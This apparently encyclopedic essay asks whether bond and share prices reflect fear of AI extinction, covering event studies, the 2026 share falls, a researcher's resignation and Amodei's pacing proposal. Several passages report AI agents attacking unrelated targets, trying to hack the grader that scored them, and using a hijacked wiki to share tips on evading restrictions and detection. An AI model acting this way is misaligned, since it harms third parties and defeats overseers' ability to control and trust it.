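The test also applies to the share falls of 14 September 2026. It can provide stronger evidence against fear of extinction as the cause than for it. If chip makers fall while bonds and software firms rise, fear of extinction is a poor explanation. But if everything falls together, the cause may be something ordinary, such as an expected rise in interest rates.

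### Why prices might not move

On 30 May 2023, the day the heads of three leading AI companies signed the Statement on AI Risk, the market value of the chip maker Nvidia passed $1 trillion for the first time. Investors may have disagreed with the statement, but prices might not move much even if many investors agreed with it, for several reasons.

The price of insurance against a crash shows how worried investors are, but there is no such price for extinction because nobody could collect on the insurance. Fear of extinction can affect markets only by making people save less, which has a much weaker influence on prices than the chance to profit from a bet.

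An investor who expects others to become frightened can borrow long-term bonds, sell them and hope to buy them back more cheaply. In the blog post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish estimated that if markets were badly underestimating how soon advanced AI would arrive, US government bonds alone were mispriced by at least $1 trillion. But the bet pays only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the winnings. If they never do, the investor pays the cost of the bet year after year and gains nothing even if the world does end.

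Few of the people who expect extinction have enough money to move a market. Prices roughly reflect the average opinion of investors, weighted by wealth, so a pension fund affects them more than a thousand worried researchers do. Pension funds and insurers also buy long-term bonds to match their promised payments, whatever their managers think about AI.

Investors' hopes about AI can also raise interest rates as much as their fears do. *Pricing Transformative AI*, an early version of Andrews and Farboodi's work on AI and bonds (2025), shows that "doom" and "bliss" have identical effects on prices in a standard model, because extra money is worthless both to people who are dead and to people who already have everything they could want. A high real interest rate could therefore mean that investors expect either one.

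Expecting faster growth can lower share prices as much as the extinction risk in the example. If γ is 2 and investors expect growth to be one percentage point faster for ever, the return they require rises by two points, to 8%, and dividends grow by 3% a year. The price is then 1/(8% − 3%), or 20 times the dividend, the same as with a permanent 1% extinction hazard. If γ is 1, the two effects of growth cancel and the price stays at 25 times the dividend.

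Uncertainty about growth instead lowers real interest rates, because cautious people save more in case growth is low. A fuller version of the formula subtracts half of γ² times the variance of growth, a measure of how widely growth might vary. With γ of 2, a standard deviation of 2% in yearly growth lowers the real rate by less than a tenth of a point, but a standard deviation of 10% lowers it by two points, which would more than offset the effect of the extinction hazard in the example.

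The same technology may also bring both growth and danger, in which case some people would accept the danger. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studied this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In one of his examples, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and society chooses how long to use it. The best choice depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people. If γ is 1, society should use AI for 40 years, which makes people about 55 times richer if they survive but carries about a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, extra wealth loses value much faster, so society should stop after four or five years, with a total risk of about 4%.

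An investor with the first set of preferences could believe in a large risk of extinction and still want companies to go ahead with the AI. While the AI was running, the simple formula would give a real interest rate of about 12%, of which only one percentage point would come from the risk of extinction.

### What long-term interest rates show

Chow and colleagues tested the growth part of the formula, because nobody can measure how extinction risk has changed over time. They compared ten-year interest rates with regular surveys in which professional forecasters predicted growth and inflation over the next ten years for 89 countries. In countries with inflation-linked bonds, real interest rates were about 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra percentage point of forecast growth. The figure was only 0.2 in a much larger sample, for which they calculated real rates from ordinary bonds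 and inflation forecasts.

Chow and colleagues put more trust in changes over time than in these levels. When growth forecasts rose over a five-year period, real rates usually rose too, by between 0.4 and 0.9 percentage points for each point of forecast growth, depending on the measure. But growth forecasts explained at most a tenth of the variation in these five-year changes, so a great deal else moves interest rates. The pattern supports the formula but does not prove that higher expected growth caused rates to rise. They planned to test for causation using announcements of new patents, but that section was still marked as in progress in their November 2023 draft.

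The evidence on extinction is more indirect. People in Malawi saved more, and spent more on education, after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which usually kills people by about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings fit the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But someone facing an early death can still leave money to their children, which would be impossible if everyone died.

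Fear of nuclear war would be a closer comparison, but the evidence from the Cold War is conflicting. Chow and colleagues wrote in a blog post that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less, but in a later paper they reported mostly the opposite.

If the formula is right, interest rates in 2022 were far too low for investors to have expected either extinction or explosive growth soon. The real rate on thirty-year US government bonds averaged 0.7% that year and was below zero in March. In late 2021 the British government had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%, so buyers accepted a guaranteed loss of purchasing power to move money fifty years into the future. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were decisively rejecting the idea of transformative AI within ten years, but accepted that investors might be wrong.

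Estimates of the long-run real interest rate in the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, the same increase that a 10% chance of extinction over ten years would produce. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tested whether AI was responsible. They took four daily estimates of the long-run rate, all based on bond prices, and added up the changes over the three days around each major AI release. If AI news had pushed rates up, those days should have accounted for much of the increase.

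Instead, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI releases. News about government borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the overall rise, and US central bank meetings for none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. AI may still have played a role, since investors may have learned about it on other days, but attributing the rise to fear of AI would require other evidence.

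### Event studies

Christensen and Rudebusch use a form of event study. The researcher picks days when a certain kind of news arrived, measures how prices moved around them and compares those movements with the ones on ordinary days.

For a single company, researchers usually look at the abnormal return, the part of a share's price change that the market's overall movement does not explain. Suppose a chip maker's shares normally move 1.5% for every 1% move in the market. On a day when the market falls 2%, they should fall about 3%. If they fall 7%, the abnormal return is −4%, and the researcher looks for news about chips.

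Abnormal returns are a good way to find out whether investors fear slower AI spending, because suppliers should then do worse than other companies. But fear of extinction would drag down the whole market, and the calculation removes the market-wide part of any fall. A researcher looking for that fear has to examine the market as a whole and, above all, government bonds.

The results also depend on the length of the window. A one-day window may miss the effect of news that leaked early, while a window of several weeks also captures the effects of inflation figures, elections and bank failures. Researchers usually deal with this by studying many events, hoping that the effects of unrelated news average out.

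### Bond yields around AI releases

The most detailed event study of AI and bonds is Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, updated July 2026). They used 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They expected long-term bond yields (the interest rates that bonds pay at their current prices) to move around those dates if investors took transformative AI seriously.

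Yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks after the release. To see whether this could be luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. For bonds of ten to twenty years, measured from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, at most about 1% of the random sets gave such an extreme result. After they adjusted for testing many bonds at once, the probability of a result this extreme arising by chance was about 4%. With a window twice as long, it was 13%, which most researchers would not count as significant.

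They then divided the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer at the time of 17 releases and further away at the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 that seemed to show faster progress.

The simple formula predicts the opposite if faster progress makes either explosive growth or extinction more likely. Taken literally, Andrews and Farboodi's model implies that each release lowered investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by about 0.1 percentage points.

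Andrews and Farboodi tested the explanation that involves extreme outcomes by comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones that mature on the same day. If investors decide that extinction before that day is less likely, both prices should rise by the same proportion, leaving their ratio unchanged. The ratio changed for bonds of nine years or longer, so a change in the perceived chance of extinction cannot be the whole explanation, although it could be part of it. Investors may also have come to expect lower inflation.

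The size of the implied fall is another reason to doubt that investors were becoming less afraid of extinction. If each of the 30 releases lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.1 percentage points, and the changes add up, the total fall is about three points. Investors would have had to start in 2022 with a yearly probability of at least 3%, or roughly one in four over ten years. That is hard to reconcile with the very low real interest rates of 2022.

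Economists have offered several explanations that don't involve extinction or slower growth. The gains from AI may go mainly to wealthy people, who save a large share of their income and put those savings into bonds. Howard Kung, James Paron and Hanno Lustig suggest in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that AI could improve the US government's finances, which would make its bonds safer and lower the interest it pays. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of insurance against an American default, which is slight evidence against this second explanation, but the insurance they studied covers only five years.

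Andrews and Farboodi had studied almost only closed models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a larger set of 47 releases. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose by about 0.1 points around the typical open one. Across all 47, the effects roughly cancelled out.

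Open releases may lead more companies to borrow and invest, which would raise interest rates even if nobody were afraid. Fear of extinction could also raise them if investors think open models are more dangerous, as some safety researchers do, because nobody can withdraw them once they are public. But Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI closer and those that pushed them back, a difference that is central to Andrews and Farboodi's results.

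All three event studies use the release dates of new models, not the dates of extinction warnings such as the pause letter or Hinton's departure from Google. They can show how investors responded to progress in AI, but provide only indirect evidence about whether investors believed the warnings.

Economic models also disagree about how bonds should respond. In Maresca's model (*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, 2025), people who are richer when transformative AI arrives end up controlling more of it, and expecting this raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16% before the AI exists. In another model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. This model allows for differences between investors, which the simple formula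 ignores. If this model is closer to the truth, the low rates of 2022 are much weaker evidence that investors did not expect transformative AI.

### Studies of share prices

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) looked for fear of AI in shares instead of bonds. Shen collected 7,787 articles about AI risks that the Wall Street Journal published between 2016 and 2025, and used software to sort their themes into seven kinds of risk. Four of these had enough news to build a daily measure: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen then tested whether shares that tended to rise with each kind of news earned higher returns than shares that tended to fall.

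Only misinformation had a reliable effect. Shares that moved most closely with it earned about 0.5% a month more than those that moved least with it, after adjusting for other known influences on returns. The effect was probably not due to misinformation itself, because the measure was highest when the newspaper was covering AI laws and policies, such as the European Union's AI Act. Shen thinks investors were responding to clearer rules.

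The study produced no usable measure for the category closest to extinction, which covers failures of AI systems and their safety, so it does not show that investors ignore the danger. Its method is also poorly suited to detecting fear of extinction, because it compares some shares with others and extinction would ruin them all equally.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) argues that people may buy AI shares because they are afraid of AI, so high prices for these shares do not prove that investors are relaxed. Someone who might lose their job to AI can buy shares that would soar if that happened, as a kind of insurance. In the paper's main example, a sudden leap in AI makes the economy 50% larger but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household with 25% less. Dividends on AI shares more than triple. If investors put the yearly chance of such a leap at 1%, AI shares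 cost about twice as much as other shares per dollar of dividends.

Investors who fear losing their jobs to AI may buy AI shares as insurance, which can raise the price of those shares relative to others. A risk of extinction makes this price gap smaller, because the insurance does not pay out if everyone dies.

AI agents wrote almost all of this paper. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, gave them a page and a half of instructions and a set of tests, and they produced the theory, the calculations and the text. Chen wrote the preface, picked the best of five drafts and corrected a handful of errors. He admits in the preface that one of the paper's formal results, about when households would want to block AI development, is wrong as written, partly because of a flaw in his instructions. The result about insurance does not depend on it, but the example shows only that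 the mechanism could explain high prices.

### The falls of February 2026

In February 2026, fears about AI pushed share prices down, but they were about jobs and profits, not extinction. Anthropic had just released add-ons that let its Claude models do routine legal and office work. On 3 February, investors sold shares in companies whose products these tools might replace. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell by about 16% in one day, and its competitor RELX fell by more than 10%. Software companies had already been losing value for months as investors wondered whether customers would keep paying for programs that AI could imitate.

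On Sunday 22 February a small investment research firm, Citrini Research, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo from June 2028. The firm presented it as a scenario, not a forecast. In the story, companies replace office workers with AI and use the savings to buy more AI. The workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut jobs too. Unemployment passes 10%, well-paid people fall behind on their mortgages, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 38%.

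The next day the real S&P 500 fell by about 1%. IBM fell by about 13%, mostly because Anthropic had announced that Claude could help to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old computer language that is important to IBM's business. President Trump had also just announced new tariffs, so it is impossible to say how much of the wider fall the memo caused.

The pattern fits a fear of lost jobs and business much better than a fear of extinction. The worst losses were at companies that AI might replace or whose customers might lose their incomes. Investors bought US government bonds that day, and long-term yields fell, whereas a greater fear of extinction should have raised those yields.

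The memo was also easy to act on. It named delivery apps and card companies among the businesses that would suffer, so an investor who believed it could sell shares in them on Monday morning and expect to survive and collect the profit. If the memo had instead predicted that everyone would die in 2028, the investor would have had no such obvious shares to sell.

Basil Halperin, who helped to write the paper on extinction and interest rates, discussed the memo on a podcast recorded on 31 March. The introduction to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) calls the memo "famous but flawed". One weakness is that if AI lets companies produce more with fewer workers, somebody receives the extra income and can spend or invest it. Governments could also tax and redistribute it, and central banks could cut interest rates. The collapse the memo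 describes happens only if all these responses are too small or too slow. The podcast also covered why interest rates still did not reflect Silicon Valley's expectations of very fast growth.

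## September 2026: a resignation and a call to slow down

On 3 September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Axios that the company's next models would be "sobering for everybody" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). Three days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs seemed "absurd" to anyone who had taken in the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A much less senior researcher at a rival company then said something similar in a post that had more than 100 million views within a day.

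### Coxon resigns

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press but told colleagues in private that they were afraid.

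ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon predicted superhuman systems that could hack anything and acquire "real power and resources". Explaining in other posts why he thought the companies carried on, he wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to build such systems first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He did not think a private company should make that decision, and he suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

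Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he did not call it fake. In an interview the next day for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that it would have to "cut corners" later if the race continued.

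He also told Axios that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so most of his three years had been at OpenAI. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, and said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned a stake in OpenAI.

Published view counts for his first post range from 104 million to 169 million, mostly because the post kept spreading. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) gave 104 million on 9 September, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 150 million the next day. The count had reached 169 million by the morning of 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026). By then the post had 790,000 likes, about one for every 214 views. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, so view counts do not measure how many people read it or agreed with it.

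### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) dates his reply to the night of the resignation. It also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, as saying that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. Marks added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

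Readers could easily attach Hubinger's probability to Coxon's deadline. Coxon gave no probability for extinction by the end of the decade, which was then three or four years away. Hubinger's figure covered ten years, and if the risk were spread evenly over that period, only about a third of it would fall before the decade ended. paddo nevertheless summarised Hubinger as putting the chance of extinction at over 10% "this decade".

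Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is better evidence than his personal estimate, because he was describing the state of work he leads. Anthropic told CBS in an official statement that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Both claims could be true, since safeguards that work on today's models may not work on a superintelligence.

### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

On Wednesday 9 September, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. He had once led OpenAI's alignment research and had since worked on AI safety for the US government. He also joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across the whole organisation. He would be a non-voting observer on the company's board.

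In his own statement, Christiano wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment, and that "most people could die". He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. That implies a higher yearly risk than Hubinger's estimate of at least 10% over ten years, but Hubinger was estimating the chance that everybody dies.

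Christiano did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Coxon had left the industry over much the same fear, but Christiano took the post because he thought OpenAI could reduce the danger significantly if it acted well, even before governments reached any agreement.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower gains in AI capabilities. In January he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but he had since signed the July statement asking for tools that would make a slowdown possible.

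In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his change of mind. One was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors. He warned that this process, if unrestrained, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

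The other is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Amodei was struck by how the agents had behaved as a group. They attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the agents tried to hack into the "grader", the system that scored their work. The damage was small, but he thought a more capable group with equally bad aims could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a hard-to-remove network of hijacked computers.

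He estimated that this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would not be existential, but he expected the possible damage to keep growing as AI became more powerful. His argument for slowing down therefore depends only on the claim that the next such incident could be much worse than the last, and readers can accept it without accepting Hubinger's estimate or believing that AI could cause extinction.

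Amodei also said that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Trying to solve their alignment problems felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, researchers could watch capable models misbehave and try to work out why. He thought an extra year or two for this work, before models reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

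This is a good answer to people who wanted a pause for alignment research, and some critics of the pause letter had made a similar complaint in 2023. It is less convincing as a reply to people who wanted time to build institutions, because governments did not need a more capable model to start tracking chips or training inspectors. By 2026, the lack of reliable ways to verify a slowdown was one of the main obstacles to agreeing on one.

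He proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier AI company would give outside experts, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check that the company was following its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trained its models, as well as the finished products.
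2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. They would need help from governments, because some of this cooperation would be legally difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify that the other side was complying.

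Of the three steps, Anthropic committed only to admitting outside evaluators, which it promised to do immediately, whatever its competitors did. It also asked governments to make the other companies do the same. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company editing them. The other two steps were requests, since no single company could carry them out. Amodei suggested that the global talks might start with something in every country's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

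Anthropic had therefore promised to let outsiders watch it, but had not promised a particular speed. The main weakness of the August pauses was that outsiders could not check them. Evaluators inside a company could help by making it harder for the company to secretly break a promise to slow down. Amodei called letting evaluators in the key step for verifying any commitment on pacing.

He also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He expected progress to still feel fast.

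### Altman and Musk agree

Altman replied on X the same day that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He called the evaluators "a great idea" and wrote that "we will do the same" (full post in Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Two of the leading companies had now said they would let in outside evaluators. Altman promised more details soon but gave no date.

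Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right." He did not say that xAI would admit evaluators or change anything else. Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*, accurately reported that three of the world's top AI chief executives had backed a slowdown on a single Saturday, but the three had not agreed to the same things.

Musk had also signed the 2023 pause letter, then announced xAI a few months later. This time his public support faded within days. President Trump rejected the idea of pacing soon after the essay appeared, and Grech (2026) wrote in *Dario Is Right* on 17 September that neither Musk nor Altman had defended it since. Their silence did not necessarily mean they had changed their position, and Altman's promise about evaluators still stood.

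### What the plan lacked

On Sunday 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo compared the essay with Coxon's posts and found that the two men agreed about the danger but not about what to do. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving capabilities, whereas Amodei ruled out a halt. Coxon had also objected to private companies making the decision, writing that the final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". paddo argued that Anthropic would still set its own pace under Amodei's plan, while evaluators watched.

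The last criticism is fair about the part of the plan that Anthropic could start at once, because Anthropic would decide for itself until governments acted. It is less fair about the rest, because Amodei asked for common limits that would also bind his own company.

Coxon also gave few details of how his proposed temporary ban would work, although a government could impose one. Fortune's reporter complained that Coxon's post left the public anxious and "unsure what to do next".

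Dave Karpf, who has spent years dissecting technology executives' manifestos, asked who would set the pace of AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition can make the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a newsletter published the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests could not be aligned. He wrote that Amodei was very worried, but not enough to delay the share sale.

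Karpf also attacked Amodei's use of the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf pointed out that banks listen to those supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator from METR can write a critical report but cannot fine Anthropic or stop a training run. The right to publish still gives evaluators some power, especially over a company that is about to ask the public for money. How much power they have depends on whether customers and investors care about what they find.

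Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, objected on different grounds when Amodei published a sequel on 30 November. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the sequel a step in the right direction but read it as implying that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. He thought making the risk that small would take many years of slower progress, and therefore an agreement with China. He wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate, partly because a pause would show China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he thought American companies should resume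 as slowly as they could without losing.

Amodei and Lifland differ mainly over how long alignment will take. In September Amodei thought a year or two could make a large difference. If he is right, the United States might be able to gain much of that time by slowing down while it is ahead, though Scher and colleagues estimate its lead at only about six months. If alignment takes many years, no plausible American lead would be long enough.

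### Why this warning spread

Better-known people had given the same warning before Coxon. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counted his resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement of its kind since 2023. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", drew about 1 million views in two days. By 13 September, Coxon's post had almost 28 times as many views as Leike's.

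Coxon's seniority cannot explain the difference. Geoffrey Hinton was far more eminent when he left Google, and Leike was a much more prominent safety researcher. Coxon had direct experience of building the models, and he gave up shares to leave, which made him harder to dismiss. But he explained giving up the shares in an interview on 9 September, when the post already had more than 100 million views, so this probably did little to start the post's spread.

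There is better evidence for the effect of his colleagues' agreement. paddo thinks it was the main cause, because earlier critics' former employers had stayed silent, whereas senior Anthropic employees confirmed this story almost at once. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that the warning became "vastly more explosive" after Hubinger's reply. Even the writer Cal Newport, a sceptic, found the replies more shocking than the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away.

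The replies were new and came early, which fits this explanation but does not prove it, because some colleagues may have spoken up only after seeing how fast the post was spreading. Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people voice an opinion they had kept to themselves once they see others doing so. If so, attention to the post would have led more colleagues to agree publicly, and their agreement would have drawn more attention.

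Hubinger's bare number probably helped too. Researchers may use a figure like 10% to express great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but Axios points out that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane or a drug. It asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Yet Hinton had publicly estimated a 10–20% chance of extinction, and Musk had gone as high as 20%, without causing anything similar, so the number alone was not enough. Hubinger's estimate came from the person in charge of the problem, who also admitted that his company had no plan for solving it.

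Events had also made the danger easier to picture. By September AI agents had attacked real companies. Nolan also described an earlier episode in which OpenAI's agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to swap tips on avoiding restrictions and detection. The same week the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to adopt "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026). Leike had no comparable incidents to point to in 2024. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that the people who shared Coxon's post had the incidents in mind.

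Lichtenberg puts more weight on the public's growing dislike of data centres. Polls showed opposition becoming a majority in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned and too late to help Hinton or Leike. The shift in opinion is well documented, but the link to Coxon's post is a guess based on timing. Someone who opposes a data centre because of electricity bills has no particular reason to worry about extinction.

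Anthropic's coming share sale gave people another reason to discuss the post. Some saw Hubinger's reply as a public-relations disaster, and others as "fear marketing" by a company that might soon be worth $2 trillion. Arguments about motives can spread a post even among people who don't believe it, though nobody has measured how much they did so here. The sale cannot fully explain the post's reach, because the post was already spreading quickly before most of this commentary appeared.

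According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. This is good evidence that he prepared the announcement with at least one newspaper. Many people who resign publicly to make a point do the same, but they rarely get 100 million views.

Luck may explain much of the rest. Lichtenberg cites the availability cascade, a process described by the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein in which people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it, so more of them repeat it. Small accidents, such as which accounts share a post first, can decide whether a cascade starts. That would explain why nearly identical warnings got 1 million views in February and 169 million in September, but this explanation is hard to test on a single case. A cascade can spread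 a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

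## How markets moved in September 2026 and after

Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk became public on the evening of Tuesday 8 September. Dario Amodei published his call for a slower pace on Saturday 12 September. Investors therefore had three trading days to respond to a warning of extinction before Amodei proposed a slowdown that might cost them money.

Investors showed little interest in warnings that AI could end civilisation. In the Axios article *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked analysts whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. "No," said Naveen Sarma of S&P, who added that whether a company might end civilisation did not come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the warnings might even help AI companies, because if AI is that dangerous, companies and governments have to buy more of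 it to defend themselves.

Others saw some risk to their money. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some people feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the company, which would dilute everyone else's. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried less about the end of humanity than about an ordinary failure with financial consequences. He cited CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company that lost a good part of its market value a few years ago after releasing a faulty software update.

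These few opinions are better evidence of what investors talk about than of what they believe. A fund manager might think Hubinger was right but never mention it at work, because no trade would help.

On Sunday 13 September, after Amodei's essay, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) reported that market watchers thought chip makers' shares would probably fall the next day. They expected the fall to be short because demand for chips, energy and computing power still exceeded supply.

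### Monday 14 September

Share prices fell first in Asia, where markets open earliest. SoftBank, a Japanese company and one of OpenAI's main investors, closed 11% lower. The Korean memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Samsung lost 6.4% and 4.1%, and South Korea's main share index, the Kospi, fell 3.3%. In Europe, ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, lost 6%, and Siemens Energy, which supplies turbines for data centres, lost more than 8%. Fan (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news service Yicai, gave a preliminary estimate that makers of chips and AI hardware lost more than $500 billion of market value worldwide that day.

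In New York the Philadelphia chip index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, had its worst day since 1 July, as Luo (2026) reported for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. The closing prices there and abroad varied enormously with what each company sells:

| Company or index | Business | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Corning | Glass and optical fibre | Down more than 13% |
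| Coherent | Lasers and optical parts | Down more than 12% |
| SoftBank | Investor in OpenAI | Down 11% |
| Marvell | Data-centre chips | Down 7.3% |
| Philadelphia chip index | 30 chip companies | Down 5.9% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | Down 3.4% |
| S&P 500 | Large American companies | Down 0.5% |
| ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday | Office and design software | Up between 4% and 7.4% |
| Palo Alto Networks | Cybersecurity | Up 13.1% |
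| CrowdStrike | Cybersecurity | Up 13.9% |

More S&P 500 shares rose than fell, according to AP's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, was down 1.3% early in the day but closed only 0.6% lower.

Reports from early in the day can mislead. Before American markets opened, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon were all down by about 1% (Caixin, 2026). By mid-morning, Alphabet was up almost 2% and Microsoft 1.6%, while Amazon had fallen further (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*). Investors seem to have first sold almost anything connected with AI, then begun to work out which companies a slowdown would hurt.

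### How much of the fall was unusual

Chip shares usually move in the same direction as the rest of the market, but by more. If they normally move 1.7% for every 1% move in the S&P 500, the index's 0.48% fall should have come with a fall of about 0.8% in chip makers' shares. They fell 5.86%, which leaves an abnormal return, the part that the market's movement does not explain, of about −5%.

The result depends little on the assumption that chip shares normally move 1.7 times as much as the market. If they moved three times as much, the expected fall would be 1.4% and the abnormal return would still be a loss of more than 4%. If anything, the calculation overstates the wider market's effect, because chip makers are part of the S&P 500. If Nvidia made up 8% of the index, its fall would account for more than half of the index's loss.

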